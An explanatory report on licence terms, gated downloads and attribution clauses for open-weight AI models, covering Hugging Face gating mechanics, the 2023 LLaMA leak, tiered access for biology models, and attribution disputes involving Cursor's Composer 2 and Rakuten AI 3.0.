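# Access gates, attribution requirements and use restrictions in open-weight AI releases

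## What is released with an open-weight model, and what a licence adds

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters other people can download and run on their own machines. Well-known families include Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss. Most of the popular models come with a licence, which sets the conditions under which others may use the files. Some licences impose almost no conditions, while others forbid particular uses, require companies to show the model's name in their products, or require large firms to make a separate agreement with the developer. Some developers also decide who may download the files. Developers rewrote many of these terms in 2026, and models from one developer can carry different licences, so a statement about a model's terms applies only to the licence file that came with it.

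### What the files contain

A language model is stored as a set of very large files of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model performs well, and afterwards they determine how it turns an input into an output. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop. Most of what that money produces is contained in the weights, so someone with a copy can avoid the expense.

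Weights cannot be run by themselves. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) counts a model as open-weight only if the developer also supplies the tokenizer (the component that splits text into the units the model reads), a full description of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input and obtain the probabilities it assigns to every possible continuation. In everyday use, the term usually means only that the weights can be downloaded.

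The training data, training code and training recipe tend not to be released with the weights. OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025 under Apache 2.0, a standard and very permissive licence, but its documentation describes the training data only as "trillions of tokens, with a focus on STEM, coding, and general knowledge" (*Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, 2026). Apertus 1.5, from a Swiss group led by ETH Zurich, EPFL and the national supercomputing centre CSCS, is at the other extreme. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists the final weights, checkpoints from intermediate stages of training, the data preparation pipelines, the training code, the evaluation software and an inventory of every training dataset with its version and licence.

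Both models are released under Apache 2.0. A licence governs what people may do with what a developer has released, and a permissive licence does not mean that the developer has released much.

The Open Source Initiative, which approves licences for open-source software, defines open source AI as a system that anyone may study, modify and share, and may use for any purpose without asking permission (reproduced in Foster, 2025, *Openness in AI and downstream governance*). According to *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026), a developer can meet this definition by releasing open weights, architecture and running code, plus detailed information about the training data. People dispute whether information about the data is enough, and whether a model with restrictions counts as open at all.

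### From the download page to a running model

Most people get these files from the Hub, a website run by the company Hugging Face, which says the site hosts more than two million models. Each model has a repository, a folder that keeps a history of its changes. It holds the weights, some configuration files and usually a model card, the documentation page visitors see first.

Getting from that page to a working model takes little effort. Hugging Face's *Downloading models* describes several ways to download the files: typing one command with the model's name, copying the whole repository with the version-control program Git, or writing a few lines of code with a supported library, which fetches the files itself. The model is then a folder on the user's disk. Software loads the weights into memory so the model can answer prompts, and the user does not need to contact the developer again.

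Users must request access to a gated model before they can download it. According to Llama's *Hugging Face* instructions, the user signs in, fills in personal information, accepts the licence and waits for Meta to review the request, which can take a few days. Once the user receives an approval email, the download works as it does for any other model.

Many people who download a model change it, creating a derivative model. There are four common ways to do this. Fine-tuning continues the training on new data, such as legal documents or text in a minority language. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained to work on top of the original. Quantization stores the weights at lower precision so that the model fits on cheaper hardware, and merging combines the weights of two or more models into one. Hugging Face's *Model Cards* documentation describes a field where the uploader can name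 the parent model, or several parents for a merge.

A model built from another model can be subject to the original model's licence terms. DeepSeek made its "distilled" models by further training other developers' base models. It released them under the MIT licence, another standard permissive licence, but the base models' own licences still apply, as Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) note in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*.

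A company that holds the weights can also run the model on its own servers and sell access to it, which is called model as a service. Customers usually connect through an application programming interface (API), which lets their programs send requests and receive answers. They get the model's outputs but not its weights, and some licence terms depend on whether users receive the weights.

### What the developer gives up

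A developer can run the same kind of service with a model it has never released. Bengio and colleagues arrange the options on a scale. At the closed end, users cannot interact with the model directly. At the next level, they can use it only through a particular application, such as a chatbot. After that, they can send requests through an API, and then fine-tune the model while it stays on the developer's machines. In the last three cases, every request passes through hardware the developer controls, so the developer can watch for misuse, filter inputs and outputs, and fix a flaw for all users at once.

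Hugging Face runs hosted services as well as downloads, and its *Terms of Service* (2022) reserves the right to suspend anyone's access at any time, with or without cause. An operator with that clause can cut off a user without first proving a breach in court.

Once people download a model, the developer loses direct control over their copies. Bengio and colleagues stress that a release is irreversible. A hosting site can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but determined users can look for a copy that someone else saved or reposted. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make people install it. Anyone with a copy can also fine-tune away the safeguards trained into the model. Chae and colleagues conclude that even where a licence's restrictions on use are legally enforceable, the developer of a downloadable model often has no practical way to detect violations.

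When another company hosts the model, that company can monitor its use. The original developer learns only what the host chooses, or has agreed, to pass on.

### Permission with conditions

So the developer of an open-weight model depends heavily on the licence. A licence permits things that would otherwise need the owner's consent, and the owner can attach conditions to that permission. Software licences rest mainly on copyright, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers model weights. Two standard software licences serve as the baseline because they impose so few conditions that stricter terms are easy to spot.

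The MIT licence is a few sentences long. The Open Source Initiative's *The MIT License* gives anyone who obtains a copy of the software permission, free of charge, to use, copy, modify, merge, publish, distribute, sublicense and sell it. The only condition is that all copies or substantial portions include the copyright notice and the permission notice. The rest of the text disclaims warranties and liability.

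Apache 2.0 is longer and dates from January 2004. Its full text, in SPDX's *Apache License 2.0* (2004), has each contributor grant a perpetual, worldwide, royalty-free copyright licence that the contributor cannot revoke. It adds something MIT never mentions, an express patent licence. A user who files a lawsuit claiming that the work infringes a patent loses that patent licence on the day of filing. Someone who passes the work on, changed or unchanged, must do four things:

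1. Give every recipient a copy of the licence.
2. Put prominent notices on any modified files stating that they have changed.
3. Keep the existing copyright, patent, trademark and attribution notices in the source form of any derivative.
4. If the original came with a text file called NOTICE, reproduce the attribution notices in it, either in a NOTICE file, in the source or documentation, or in a display where such notices normally appear.

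Apache 2.0 also does not grant permission to use the licensor's trademarks, except for customary use in describing where the work came from. A firm may therefore state that its product derives from gpt-oss, but the licence gives it no right to trade under OpenAI's name.

Neither the MIT nor the Apache licence requires users to register, ask permission, pay, publish their changes or display the model's name, and neither restricts the fields in which the model can be used. Their conditions apply to copies. A company that runs a model under either licence on its own servers and sells the answers does not distribute the weights, so on a plain reading it does not have to give its customers any notice. A developer that wants credit or payment from hosting companies has to add a clause requiring it, and several have.

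Apache 2.0 also lets someone who modifies the work put additional or different terms on the modifications, or on the derivative as a whole, as long as they still meet the original conditions. An Apache model can therefore have descendants with restrictive licences. Someone who builds on a restrictively licensed model can't release the result under Apache, because they can't pass on rights they never received. *License Distribution on Hugging Face* (2026), by the analyst firm RedMonk, mentions models that uploaders trained using Llama and then labelled Apache, which they had no right to do.

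### Who gets the file, and what the holder may do with it

A developer that releases weights has two options left: it can control who gets the file, and it can set terms on what the holder does afterwards. Llama is released with both a review before the download and a custom licence (one that a developer writes for its own models) that applies after it, so the two are easy to confuse.

Apertus 1.5 is released under a plain Apache 2.0 licence, which does not restrict use. However, the two final models are behind a gated download. Xu and colleagues explain that the gate records the user's assent to a separate acceptable use policy, which lists forbidden uses. The gate also lets the project contact the people who deploy the model when there is an update.

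This arrangement is weak because Apache 2.0 lets a person who has passed the gate give the weights to a friend, and its four redistribution conditions do not include passing on the policy or sending the friend back to the gate. The friend then holds a properly licensed copy without having agreed to anything. Chae and colleagues make the more general point that Apache 2.0 grants broad rights and lists its redistribution conditions exhaustively, which leaves no room for limits on use that a developer announces elsewhere. A gate works only at the moment of download. Licence terms are weaker at that moment because nobody checks anything, but they can pass with the file to each new holder if the drafter requires it.

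The terms that go beyond the baseline come in a handful of kinds:

- A gated download makes the user accept conditions, give personal details or obtain approval before the files become available.
- An attribution requirement is a duty to keep notices, show the model's name to users or put it in the name of a derivative.
- A use restriction forbids particular uses, either in the licence itself or through an acceptable use policy that the licence makes binding.
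- A pass-on clause obliges anyone who shares the model or a derivative to impose the same restrictions on the next recipient.
- A territorial exclusion withholds permission from people or companies in named places.
- A ban on training rivals stops the user from building competing models with this one or its outputs.
- A commercial threshold is a level of revenue or users above which the licensee must get permission, pay or show credit.
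- A non-commercial licence allows research and similar uses and leaves business use out.

Developers combine these freely. The Responsible AI Licences (RAILs) allow free reuse except for a list of harmful uses, and use a pass-on clause to keep the list attached. Other developers alter a standard licence. Some models from Moonshot's Kimi family and from the French company Mistral carry a "Modified MIT License", which RedMonk considers neither MIT nor open source because of the modifications.

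### The licence tag

Hugging Face shows a short licence label on each model's page and lets visitors filter searches by it. The label comes from a line the uploader writes at the top of the model card, such as "license: mit". For a custom licence, Hugging Face tells uploaders to enter "other" and add the licence's name and a link to its text.

The tag is therefore the uploader's statement, and it can be wrong, as with the Llama derivatives labelled Apache, or missing. Model cards are optional, according to Hugging Face's *LLM Course documentation*, and when RedMonk scanned about 2.9 million models in May 2026, almost 70 percent carried no licence. The "Modified MIT" models usually appear under "other", which is correct, but a visitor has to open the licence file to see what was modified.

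A model released without a licence may still be covered by its host's terms of service. Under Hugging Face's terms, effective September 2022, anyone who makes a repository public grants every other user a perpetual licence to use, reproduce, distribute and make derivative works of its contents. However, the grant covers doing so "through our Services and functionalities", and it is unclear what that allows once the file is on a company's own server.

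## Gated downloads

Gated downloads vary in how closely they screen users. At the lightest gates, the user clicks to accept the terms and the download opens at once. Some developers also ask for a name, an employer, a country or an intended use, but let in everyone who completes the form. At the strictest gates, the developer's staff read each request and decide whether to grant access. Only review by a person, or by a program that applies real criteria, can exclude someone who is willing to fill in a form.

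*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) puts gated models at a few percent of Hugging Face downloads, but these models include major families such as Llama.

### How a gate works on Hugging Face

Models on Hugging Face start out ungated. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, a documentation page, the model's author turns the gate on in the settings and then chooses between automatic approval, which is the default, and manual approval. The user then goes through these steps:

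1. The user logs in and opens the model's page in a browser. A script cannot submit the request.
2. The page shows the author's message, any extra questions and a button to agree and send the request. Pressing it shares the user's username and email address with the author.
3. Under automatic approval, the files become available immediately. Under manual approval, the request joins a queue.
4. To download the files with a program, the user supplies a token, a string of characters that identifies their account.

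Even the simplest gate on Hugging Face collects an email address. Authors can add text boxes, checkboxes, menus and a list of countries. Hugging Face's sample form has fields for company, country and purpose, and a checkbox for agreeing to non-commercial use only. The documentation doesn't describe any check on the answers, so any checking is left to the author.

The author sees separate lists of pending, accepted and rejected users, and can download a report with each user's username, full name, email address, status and time of request. A developer with many applicants can automate the decisions, using criteria or information gathered elsewhere. Meta, for example, initially took requests for Llama 2 on its own website. Other developers require payment before approving a request.

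The author can withdraw a user's access at any time and without notice, even if the approval was automatic. A rejected user cannot apply again, and the author can choose whether to give a reason, which may be up to 200 characters long. Hugging Face's October 2026 documentation adds a less severe option called a reset, in which the user loses access, gets an email and must agree to the terms again before reapplying. A developer that has changed its terms could use a reset to get users to agree to the new ones.

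Hugging Face lets paying organisations put several models behind one gate with a feature called *Gating Group Collections*. One approval gives a user access to every model in the group, including models the organisation adds after the approval.

### What the developer gets

The first benefit of a gate is a record of assent. The developer can show that a particular account agreed to the terms at a particular time, whereas visitors to an ordinary repository may never open the licence file. Whether clicking to agree creates a binding contract is a separate legal question.

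The developer also gets a list of people to contact, but it leaves out anyone who got the model without passing the gate. Hugging Face grants access only to individuals, so if one engineer downloads the weights to a company server, the developer sees only that engineer's name, even if many colleagues use the weights.

The third benefit is screening. An author can read a user's stated country and employer before approving a request. Authors can also set an automatic block on users in the European Union, based on IP address. Hugging Face suggests the block for models whose terms prohibit distribution in the EU, although its sample settings combine it with an MIT licence, which has no such restriction.

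Screening by employer already happens in biology. Google DeepMind lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its model for predicting protein structures, through an API. According to Carter and Butchello's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), the company offers the weights only to people who show an academic or other non-commercial affiliation.

Access gates don't affect files that someone already has. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer loses certain powers over each downloaded copy, including the power to revoke access. Revoking someone's access on Hugging Face stops them from downloading the files again, but the copy on their disk keeps working.

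### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023, Meta announced its first LLaMA language models and described the release as a step toward "further democratizing access" to AI research. It offered the weights only to selected researchers and said it would approve applicants case by case, CyberScoop reported.

About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan. Copies then spread as torrents, in which people who have a file send pieces of it directly to others. Someone asked Meta, on its page on the code-sharing site GitHub, to add a torrent link to the project. Meta sent takedown requests to websites, but a torrent has no central host that can act on such a request.

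In June 2023, US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask what had gone wrong. They wrote that Meta's vetting and safeguards appeared "to have been minimal" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta, Warn of Misuse*, 2023).

Better vetting might have delayed the leak, but it probably would not have prevented one for long. Suppose each approved person has an independent probability *p* of leaking the file. With *n* people, the probability of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. As a hypothetical example, if *p* is 0.001, the probability is about 63 percent with 1,000 recipients and above 99 percent with 5,000. A gate fails if even one recipient leaks the file, but a research release is more useful when more people receive it.

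Meta changed its approach with Llama 2 in July 2023. It offered the model to businesses as well as researchers, under a custom licence that allowed redistribution, but kept the official download gated. According to Intel's *How to Enable Hugging Face*, an approval email should arrive within one working day. Meta used much the same arrangement for later versions. The gate mainly served to collect names and agreements. It could not keep the weights secret, because the licence allowed people who had them to share them.

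### Ungated copies and refused applicants

Meta's gate on Llama applies only to Meta's own repository. If someone downloads the model through that gate, quantizes it and uploads the smaller version to Hugging Face with the licence attached, the new repository, like any other, is ungated unless the uploader adds a gate.

The upload may be permitted, since the licence allows redistribution on certain conditions. But Meta does not collect email addresses from people who download this version and cannot refuse them access. "Gated" describes a download page rather than a model, because the same weights can be gated on one page and ungated on another under the same licence.

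Longpre and colleagues found that three groups that specialise in converting models for easier use accounted for over 22 percent of downloads of models created in the year to August 2025. A converted version of Llama 3.2 was among that year's ten most downloaded models. Many of the originals, such as Alibaba's Qwen models, never had a gate, so the 22 percent doesn't measure how many downloads bypass gates. Still, a developer that uses its gate to list its users should expect the list to be badly incomplete.

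A developer can use a licence to forbid users from sharing a gated download. Carter and Butchello recommend such a licence for higher-risk biology tools, and suggest that the developer ask users to sign the licence instead of clicking to accept it.

In the forum thread *Hugging Face Gated Community*, a user reported that their request for Llama 3.2 was rejected without a reason. They wanted to know why so they could decide whether to look for an alternative. A reply in another thread, *Unable to access Llama 3.3 despite attaining it through Llama.com*, says that Meta's staff make the decision and Hugging Face does not normally intervene. Rejected users cannot reapply, so they have no way to appeal.

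The effect of a refusal is also unclear. It blocks one account from one repository. It does not mean the developer has found that the applicant broke the licence, and if the licence is offered to the public, the refusal does not obviously forbid the applicant from using the model.

### Gating for safety

Some developers and biosecurity researchers want gates to keep dangerous capabilities away from people who would misuse them. The argument is strongest for specialised biology models. Developers can train a chatbot to refuse to help with a weapon, but according to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), biological models cannot assess the user's intent or refuse a request, so preventing misuse depends mostly on outside controls such as deciding who gets access.

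Carter and Butchello, writing for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit security organisation, propose four levels of risk. Their proposed checks are lighter if the developer keeps the weights and offers access through an API.

| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
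| 2, low | General model of proteins or genomes, without experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that evade immunity | Legitimate users with a reason for access | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Trained on dangerous pathogens and validated with new experiments | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the model | Legitimate users with a reason for access |

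At level 2, the developer would check an email address or phone number and an affiliation. At level 3, it might hold a video call or inspect an identity document, and look for publications. At level 4, it would also check the project, and could ask for grant documents or contact a colleague who knows the plans.

Microsoft and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science recently set up tiered access to data and tools from a study of DNA screening. Companies that make DNA to order screen the requested sequences for dangerous ones, and the study tested whether AI tools could disguise such sequences. The researchers restricted some of the material because others could use it to evade the screening. AlphaFold 3 is a better-known case of gated weights, but it is a less clear example of gating to prevent misuse, because commercial developers also weigh business interests.

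In cybersecurity, the prominent recent example of restricted access is GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI made available to vetted defenders in August 2026, though not as a gated download. In testing, it responded to 95 percent of requests for advanced cybersecurity work, against 1.5 percent for the general model GPT-5.6-Sol, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). OpenAI also takes applications for access in biology, and its *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires organisations to describe themselves and their intended uses. Successful applicants get a hosted service and never receive the weights, so OpenAI can end a customer's access.

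*Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes gated downloads for powerful models. Most models would stay open, but only credentialed researchers could download those that cross a safety threshold but have clear scientific value. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), from the open-weight developer Thinking Machines, is more cautious. It favours widening access in stages because a release is irreversible. The stages it suggests include monitored API access, hosted fine-tuning and vetting defenders.

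The cautious approach seems right where a single leaked copy could do great harm. A gate adds effort and removes anonymity, which may deter casual misusers, but after the LLaMA leak it seems unlikely to contain a model. Carter and Butchello mention a middle course for the riskiest tools, in which approved users work with the weights on protected servers that block file exports.

### What gates cost researchers

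Light registration has support among biologists, who already register to use resources such as GISAID, a database of virus genomes. Many of the experts Carter and Butchello interviewed thought that confirming an email address and an affiliation could reduce risk without much burden. This is informed opinion from about twenty interviews, not a measurement of misuse prevented. *Position*, a workshop paper on restricting advanced biological models, adds that only a small community legitimately needs such specialised systems, which would limit how many people a gate wrongly excludes.

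That reasoning applies less well to cybersecurity, where almost any organisation may need to defend itself. ORF Middle East's *The Hugging Face Hack* objects that nobody drawing up a list of a few hundred approved organisations can anticipate who will be attacked next. The objection is about hosted American models, but a gate on downloads would have the same problem.

Complaints about ordinary gated models are more mundane. One user in *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending* was waiting for access to several Llama models and did not know when a decision would come. In Shao's *Meta LLaMA model access granted but still restricted on Hugging Face*, an academic user had Meta's approval but still could not open the files, and the reply suggested that Meta's and Hugging Face's approval systems were independent. These posts show that delays and mix-ups occur, but not how often. A delay of a few days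 matters little to a long project but more to a class, where every student needs an account and a separate approval.

Exclusion is harder to fix. Checks on "legitimacy" favour people at established, well-funded institutions, as Carter and Butchello acknowledge, and disadvantage newer organisations and researchers in poorer countries. Carter and Butchello's interviewees asked for flexible criteria and a human reviewer. Both make the gate fairer but more expensive to run, and a small laboratory with high staff turnover may struggle to maintain even a simple registration system.

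Gated downloads also raise privacy concerns, because the developer learns who wants its model and, if it asks, what for. One interviewee warned that some scientists may not want to identify themselves because their research interests could expose them to funding cuts or intimidation. Developers ask about intended use as a safety measure, but answering means that applicants, who may work for a competitor, have to disclose unpublished plans.

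Gated material also makes research harder to repeat, especially when its terms forbid sharing. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) used text from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a gated dataset of chatbot conversations whose licence prohibits redistribution, so its published materials could not include that text. They include instructions for reconstructing the selection and hashes of the text, which are short fingerprints that other researchers can use to check their copy after getting access to the dataset.

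## Attribution requirements

Many licences require users to keep notices, display the model's name and include it in the names of derivatives. A company can meet one of these requirements while breaching another.

### Notices, labels and names

The duty to keep notices comes from ordinary software licences such as MIT, whose notices "shall be included in all copies or substantial portions of the Software". The Chinese developers MiniMax and Moonshot AI copied this wording into the licences they wrote for their models.

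Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* (2025) prescribes the text of the attribution notice. Anyone who distributes copies must include a copy of the agreement and a file called "Notice", which states that "Llama 4 is licensed under the Llama 4 Community License" and gives Meta's copyright line.

Few people read the notices that must accompany copies of a model, and a hosting company does not have to show them to its customers because it gives out no copies. Developers that want customers to know the model's name need a license clause that requires companies to display it. Llama 4's clause requires anyone who offers the model, or a product or service containing it, to "prominently display 'Built with Llama'" on a related website, user interface, blog post, about page or product documentation.

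Meta also controls what people call their derivatives. Anyone who uses Llama 4 to create or improve another AI model and makes it available to others must "include 'Llama' at the beginning of any such AI model name". A law firm that fine-tunes Llama 4 and publishes the result could call it Llama-Lawyer, but not Lawyer-Llama. If the firm keeps the model to itself, it can use any name.

The naming rule was narrower in Meta's Llama 3 licence, which required names to begin with "Llama 3" only for models made with the Llama materials themselves. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024), a marked-up comparison of the two licences, shows that Meta removed the number and extended the rule to models trained on Llama's outputs. According to Meta's FAQ, the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences did not let people train other models on outputs, but from Llama 3.1 onwards they may do so if they give the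 correct credit. A small model can therefore need "Llama" in its name even though it contains none of Llama's weights, and the clause sets no minimum amount of Llama-written text in the training data.

A developer that requires its name in other people's products has to let them use its trademark. Meta's licence allows people to use "Llama" as a mark only as far as its rule on naming models requires. They must follow Meta's brand guidelines, and any goodwill that results belongs to Meta. This permission doesn't cover the "Built with Llama" label, which presumably falls under the licence's general allowance for customary use in describing the model.

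### Which products need a label

Llama 4's display requirement applies to products of any size, so a student who puts a free Llama chatbot online needs the label too. Moonshot AI limited its requirement to large commercial products when it released Kimi K2 in July 2025. The licence file in its repository adds a paragraph to the MIT text requiring these products to "prominently display 'Kimi K2' on the user interface". The developer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quotes the same paragraph, with the new model's name, from the licence for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026.

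| Model | Label | Where it must appear | Which products need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 | "Built with Llama" | Website, user interface, blog post, about page or documentation | Any product or service offered to others |
| Kimi K2 and K2.5 | The model's name | User interface | Commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue |
| Kimi K3 | "Kimi K3" | User interface | The same, with exemptions for internal use and for access through Moonshot or a certified host |
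| MiniMax M3 | "Built with MiniMax M3" | Website, user interface, blog post, about page or documentation | Any product in commercial use |

Kimi's revenue threshold of $20 million a month is $240 million a year, so most companies will never have to show the Kimi name. Those that do must show it in the product itself. MiniMax's attribution requirement applies to many more companies but is easy to meet, because a line on an about page is enough. It's hard to say what "prominently" means on a page of documentation.

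Moonshot's thresholds apply to the product rather than the company, so a bank with billions in revenue could use Kimi K2 in a small product without a label. But a product above the threshold seems to need the label even if Kimi handles only one minor feature, since the clause counts the whole product's revenue. The clause is also hard to apply to an API-only service, which may have no screen to display the name on.

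MiniMax's trigger is also broad because its licence defines commercial use as any use "primarily intended for commercial advantage or monetary compensation", including paid products that "utilize, incorporate, or rely on" the model. In a discussion on the Hugging Face page for M2.7, an earlier model with the same definition as M3, a user asked whether writing a commercial application with the model's help would count. If it does, an application with no AI in it might need a "Built with" line because someone used the model to write its code. Ryan Lee of MiniMax replied that personal use was free and that businesses should get in touch, but did not answer the question.

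Companies can also overlook a requirement to display a model's name. ScanCode LicenseDB, a database of software licences, categorises the Kimi K2 licence as "Permissive" in its entry *Moonshot AI Modified MIT 2025*. A company that screens licences by category alone would not learn that a successful product has to display Kimi's name.

### Composer 2 and Kimi K2.5

The best-known dispute over a display clause involves Cursor, an AI coding tool made by the American company Anysphere. In March 2026 Cursor launched Composer 2, a model it promoted as "frontier-level coding intelligence". According to VentureBeat, the announcement did not mention that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5.

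A developer who posts as Fynn found out within hours by routing Cursor's requests through a proxy, a program that relays and records traffic between an application and the internet. The requests contained the model's internal identifier, which included the string "kimi-k2p5-rl". The "rl" stands for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. Cursor quickly closed the gap that had exposed the identifier.

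Lee Robinson, Cursor's vice president of developer education, confirmed the connection. In a post reproduced by Dataconomy, he wrote that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the base. He added that Cursor was following the licence. Aman Sanger, a co-founder, acknowledged that not mentioning Kimi in the launch post had been a mistake.

The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) explains why the team chose Kimi K2.5 as its base model. The team compared candidates on their coding knowledge and their ability to predict Cursor's own code and track changing state, and also considered how well they would run. It then trained Kimi K2.5 further on a large dataset of mostly code, and applied reinforcement learning to coding tasks.

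Composer 2 is therefore a derivative of Kimi K2.5 in the ordinary sense, and Moonshot's display clause expressly covers derivative works. Cursor also seems to have been far above the revenue threshold. Commenters on Hacker News cited reports that its annualised revenue had passed $2 billion, or about $167 million a month. If the public licence governed Cursor's use, Cursor had to show "Kimi K2.5" prominently in its interface, and naming the model in a technical report or social media post would not have been enough.

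But Cursor may have been using the model under other terms. On 20 March, Moonshot's official Kimi account congratulated the Cursor team and said it was proud to have provided the foundation. It added that Cursor accessed the model through Fireworks AI, a hosting company, "as part of an authorized commercial partnership" (statement reproduced by Willison).

A developer can offer the same model to different customers on different terms, so Moonshot could have agreed to let Fireworks' customers leave out the label. Moonshot's statement confirms that it had authorised the use, but does not describe the terms or mention the display clause. It is therefore unclear whether the agreement removed the duty to display the label or Moonshot chose not to insist on it. The statement also refers to Fireworks' platform for reinforcement learning and for running the model, but does not say who held the weights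 during the earlier stage of training.

VentureBeat described the use as commercially licensed, but also suggested that Cursor might not have been meeting the attribution requirement at first. Moonshot's statement supports the claim that the use was licensed. Whether Cursor breached the requirement depends on the terms of the Fireworks agreement, and nobody has established that it did. Cursor did fail to tell its customers about the base model, as Sanger admitted, but that is separate from breaching the licence. Moonshot, which had the right to complain under the licence, publicly approved of the use.

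Some Hacker News commenters thought a company could escape the clause in Moonshot's licence by having a related firm modify the model and license the result back. The argument looks weak if the related firm hands over the weights, because the licence text must accompany every copy and the clause covers derivatives. It is stronger if the company only sends requests to someone else's server, because the company never receives a copy and could argue that it never accepted the licence.

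The licence for Kimi K3, whose weights Moonshot released in July 2026, explicitly exempts products of any size from needing the label if they access the model through Moonshot's own services or "certified inference partners". It also requires some large hosting businesses to make a separate agreement with Moonshot.

Cursor changed its practice with its next model, Composer 2.5. The announcement on Cursor's forum has a bullet point headed "Built on Kimi K2.5", and the product page also names the base model.

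### Rakuten AI 3.0 and DeepSeek

A dispute in Japan the same month concerned notices. On 17 March 2026 the technology company Rakuten (2026) released Rakuten AI 3.0 under Apache 2.0. It had developed the model as part of a government-backed programme and described it as Japan's largest high-performance AI model. In the model card, Rakuten credits "the best from the open-source community" without naming any other developer's model.

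The card also lists 671 billion parameters. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, reported that this figure and the model's other settings matched those of DeepSeek V3. According to the site, Rakuten first uploaded the model without DeepSeek's MIT licence file and added a NOTICE file later, which critics called "license laundering".

If Rakuten did build on an MIT-licensed version of DeepSeek V3, it could modify the model, rename it, promote it as its own and release its own work under Apache 2.0. The MIT licence does not require a mention of DeepSeek in a press release or on a model card. It does require the copyright and licence notices to stay with copies of the model, so a missing licence file would have been a breach until Rakuten added one. The version matters because DeepSeek applied MIT to the improved V3 it released in March 2025, not to the December 2024 original, according to SiliconANGLE's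 *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025).

The evidence is weaker here than for Composer 2, whose base model both Cursor and Moonshot confirmed. The account of Rakuten's missing file comes from a secondary source. Matching settings are strong grounds for suspicion, but they show only that two models have the same architecture. A developer could also end up with the same settings by copying a published design and training new weights from scratch, although that would be expensive.

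Critics were angry mainly that both companies had presented someone else's work as their own. The licences address this unevenly. Moonshot's clause would have required Cursor to show Kimi's name to its users unless Moonshot agreed otherwise, while DeepSeek's permissive licence lets a company leave DeepSeek out of its marketing as long as it keeps the licence notice in a text file.

### What developers and the public get from attribution

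The simplest reason to require attribution is fairness, since a developer that gives away weights it paid to train may want recognition in return. In the Hacker News discussion, one Cursor customer disliked the company passing off someone else's model as its own, while another cared only about the model's quality. Others pointed out that companies often sell another manufacturer's goods under their own brand. In those arrangements the manufacturer has agreed to stay anonymous, whereas a developer that includes a display clause in its license has not.

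Attribution requirements also advertise the developer. A "Built with Llama" line shows Meta's brand to people who have never visited its download page, and the naming rule puts "Llama" at the start of every published derivative's name. This promotion costs Meta little, and the company charges most users nothing for the models.

Requiring hosts to display a developer's name can hurt the developer's reputation if they run its model badly. In a post quoted in the M2.7 discussion, Lee complained that some hosting companies ran badly degraded versions of MiniMax's models, for example by quantizing them too aggressively, and that users blamed MiniMax for the results. A user replied that instead of demanding credit, MiniMax should use its trademark to stop hosts from using the MiniMax name unless they met a quality standard. This is a good objection to the display clause. M2.7's licence at least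 required permission for all commercial use, so MiniMax could refuse bad hosts. Under M3's licence, a business whose products earn $20 million a year or less only has to send MiniMax a one-time notice, and it must display the name however badly it runs the model.

Attribution could also help people trace a model's origin, which matters when someone finds a security flaw in a base model and needs to know which products inherited it. In a report on American companies' use of Chinese models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China warn that a model can be "adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without anyone disclosing its origin. One of their examples is Composer 2, whose base model became publicly known "only after an independent developer identified the underlying model" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese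 AI, House Says*, 2026).

Existing attribution clauses are poor tools for tracing which model a product uses. "Built with Llama" identifies a family of models but not the version, and Meta made this worse when it dropped the version number from its naming rule. Kimi's label includes the version, but small products don't have to display it. Many models have no display clause. Bot Mutiny reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen for a support assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. Willison noted in July 2025 that all of that month's Qwen models were under Apache 2.0, which would not require Airbnb to tell its guests which model it uses.

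The committees recommend an AI bill of materials, which lists the components in an AI product, and a standard for recording where models come from. A bill of materials could record the exact model version and every later modification, which would be more useful to a security team than an attribution notice on a website. It would also cover models whose developers don't require attribution.

Attribution clauses are even weaker as a way to disclose foreign origin. Customers who see the label "Kimi K2.5" will know that a Chinese company made the model only if they already recognize the name. The developer can also waive the label in a private deal, and the large companies that cross Moonshot's thresholds are the most likely to negotiate one. Both sides may prefer not to disclose the model's origin. VentureBeat argues that companies have an incentive to obscure the connection when the base model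 is Chinese. Faisal (2026), in *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models*, reports that Anysphere has since told the House committees that it will explore phasing out Chinese models because of geopolitical risk. A government that wants to know which models its suppliers use would do better to ask for that information in its contracts.

### Clutter and open-source norms

Attribution duties add up when a product uses several models. A large commercial service that sends some requests to Llama 4, some to MiniMax M3 and some to its own copy of Kimi K3 would need two "Built with" lines and Kimi's name in its interface. This is inconvenient but manageable, since the two lines can appear on the same about page.

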